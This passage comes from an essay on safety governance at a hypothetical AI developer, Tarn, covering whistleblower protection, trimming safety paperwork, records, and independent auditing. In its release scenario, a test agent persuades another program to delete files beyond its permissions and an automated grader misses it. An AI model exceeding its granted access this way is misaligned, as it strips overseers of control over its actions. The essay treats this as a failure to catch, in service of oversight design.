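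A promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it says so, and that an employment contract can cancel them. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article by the news outlet Transformer, points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts. Tarn should put its promise into employment contracts and share agreements, where a court can enforce it. It should also promise not to use lawyer-client confidentiality to withhold records from someone who alleges retaliation. AIWI could not find this promise in OpenAI's policy.

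OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Any workable definition needs this exclusion, but a vindictive manager could use it to disguise retaliation. In some misconduct cases, OpenAI may contact the person who reported 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation, which is too early to catch a poor annual review or a missing bonus. Tarn's independent director should compare the person's rating, pay and duties before and after the next annual review. She cannot do this for anonymous reporters, but she can ask them through the outside service whether anything has changed.

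AIWI cites research in which over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This does not prove that internal reporting is riskier, because most people may report internally first. But the law sometimes gives people more protection if they report externally. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have also reported to the US financial regulator. Tarn should tell staff this and suggest that they get independent legal advice, even though its managers would prefer to hear about problems first.

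Tarn can still protect its secrets. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the policy that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. Tarn could keep a similar rule but should give examples of what people may say and to whom.

### Measuring culture without adding clutter

Tarn's board should decide before the survey opens what result would make it act, just as the head of safety sets the release criteria before testing. Otherwise the board can explain away any score. The researcher should rely on interviews for the smallest teams, such as the one that tests for dangerous capabilities.

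The survey and its follow-up will add to Tarn's paperwork, and safety paperwork tends to accumulate. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, defines safety clutter as waste within a safety activity that uses up time and attention without making work safer. The researchers held focus groups with 29 construction professionals and, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), spent about 200 hours observing work on 11 building sites. One worker spent more than 90 minutes on forms every morning. Another described three meetings that began at 6.25 and delayed work until 9.25.

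Clutter builds up because companies find it easy to add a requirement, particularly after an accident, and hard to remove one. Raheemy and colleagues argue that an activity usually becomes clutter because of how a company carries it out, so the same activity can be useful in one place and wasteful in another. One person they quote received a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, and thought managers only wanted the numbers. The researchers call this a "dead-end" because the reports lead to no action. Applying Tarn's sixth clause should reveal such cases, but the right response may be to have somebody read the reports rather than abolish them.

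The study did not test whether removing clutter prevents injuries. *The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) describes a test of this in 30 Australian supermarkets. Ten stores carried on as before, while 20 could drop every safety procedure that the law did not require, and 19 of them stopped using a monthly pack of checklists and activities. Ten of the 20 also attended workshops on managing safety for themselves, and Oberg reports that only this group had a significant fall in injuries that kept people off work. The supermarket chain funded the research, the groups were small, and staff may have reported fewer of their injuries. Still, the result suggests that removing paperwork works best when a company replaces it with something better.

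A German bakery chain with 145 stores provides stronger evidence about the effect on staff. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) asked staff which checklists took the most time for the least benefit. The company removed two of them in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Sales in those stores rose by 2.7%, while food waste and theft did not increase and scores from undercover shoppers did not fall. According to RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire*, departures fell by 35% among trained workers and store managers but rose by 20% among untrained workers, who may have relied on the structure the checklists provided.

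The stores that lost the checklists were also told that management trusted them, which may explain some of the improvement. Afterwards the company abolished one checklist everywhere but restored the other, which had helped one shift pass information to the next. All the benefits came from stores where regional managers had predicted that removal would work. Tarn should likewise ask the people who use a form before suspending it, watch new staff especially closely, and be ready to restore the form.

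A bakery can discover within months that it needed a checklist, but an AI developer may not need its emergency plan for years. If a company uses the plan once a decade on average, judging it only by the past year's decisions would mean rejecting it in most years. Tarn should judge rarely used documents by whether staff use them in a drill.

It must also distinguish between retiring a form and destroying the completed copies. The EU code requires signatories to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, and technical documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

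### An objection two days before launch

Tarn plans to release an agent on a Thursday. Before testing began, the head of safety wrote that the release would not go ahead if the agent exceeded its permissions in more than two of 1,000 test runs. An automated grader counted one violation, so the agent passed.

On Tuesday morning an engineer called Mara picks 200 of the logs at random and reads them herself. In three of them, the agent persuaded another program to delete files that it had no permission to delete. The grader had missed all three. That is a rate of 1.5%, and the limit is 0.2%. The sample is small, but even the low end of the 95% interval (about 0.5% to 4.3%) is above the limit. She enters a stop, and the software locks the release.

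The head of safety asks two engineers to read all 1,000 logs, and they find 11 violations by Wednesday afternoon. The head of product points out that most of the deleted files were temporary and that a competitor will launch on Friday. He asks the chief executive for an override. To grant it, she would have to sign her reasons and defend them to the independent director, and she decides to wait. Mara receives a written answer that evening. The engineers fix the agent and the grader. The agent commits one violation in 1,000 new runs, and Tarn releases it a week late.

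The policy would also have worked if the engineers had shown that Mara misread the logs and Tarn had then launched on Thursday, because the launch date would still have depended on what they found.

Another company could have the same six clauses but managers who have already decided to launch on Thursday, whatever Mara says. Its records would differ from the first company's.

| Record | Working policy | Theatrical policy |
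|---|---|---|
| Deployment log | Lock on Tuesday, lifted by the head of safety after the new tests | No lock, because a manager asked Mara to send an email instead |
| Answer to Mara | Wednesday, with the count of 11 and the planned repair | The following Monday, thanking her for her valuable input |
| Release criteria | Unchanged since before testing | Edited on Wednesday night to exclude "low-severity" violations |
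| Override | A request, and the chief executive's reasons for refusing | None, because nobody called the edit an override |
| Follow-up | A corrected grader, and a check on Mara's next annual review | A presentation on lessons learned, and Mara's transfer to another team |
| Annual summary | One stop, one late release | All objections answered, no stops, no overrides |

The company practising governance theatre has the more reassuring annual summary, and every statement in it is true. A board or regulator that read only the summaries might worry more about Tarn. Inspectors should therefore start with records that managers cannot easily edit, such as the deployment log and the history of changes to the criteria, and compare the dates. These checks matter more now that a language model can write a year's worth of convincing meeting minutes in an afternoon.

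### Which clauses need an outsider

In first-party assurance, a company checks itself. In second-party assurance, a customer, investor or business partner checks the company, usually under a contract. In third-party assurance, someone independent of both sides checks the company.

Tarn can check clauses 2 and 6 mostly by itself. Its internal auditor can compare the dates of objections and answers, and staff will know whether they are filling in fewer forms. She should also ask a few objectors whether the answer dealt with their point, because she cannot tell from the dates whether they got a stock reply.

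A customer can add some pressure. A hospital that buys Tarn's model could make the contract conditional on seeing the release criteria and the overrides. But it will mainly want to know whether the model is safe for its own patients and records. It has less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon, so second-party checks are weakest for harms to people outside the contract.

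The other four clauses need someone independent. For clause 1, an outsider should choose the day of a rehearsed stop, because managers who know the date can prepare for it. Under clause 3, the head of the company signs overrides, and few employees could safely tell her she was wrong. Clause 4 has to work for reports about her too. Clause 5 depends on honest answers, which staff are more likely to give if Tarn never holds the raw data.

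The EU code defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. An assessor who earned half her income from Tarn would not qualify. The independent director, rather than the chief executive, should choose the assessor and agree a fixed fee for several years, so that the assessor does not lose the next contract over an unwelcome report. Anthropic moved in this direction in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. The assessor's report should also state what she examined, when, and what Tarn did not let her see, as embedded assessors at larger developers would need to do.

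None of this prevents Tarn's leaders from ignoring the policy when a rival is about to launch. The chief executive could sign an override every time, or persuade the board to repeal the clause. Tarn can make this slower and more visible by requiring 60 days' public notice before it weakens any clause, and by letting the independent director publish her disagreement. Customers and staff would then have time to react, although a board determined to launch can repeal the notice period too.

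A regulator can impose costs that the board cannot remove by a vote. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. The inspections reduced injuries, with no detectable loss of jobs. Inspectors of AI developers have much less to go on than inspectors of ordinary workplaces, who can recognise a hazard such as a missing guard rail. With Tarn's policy, they would at least know which logs to ask for.
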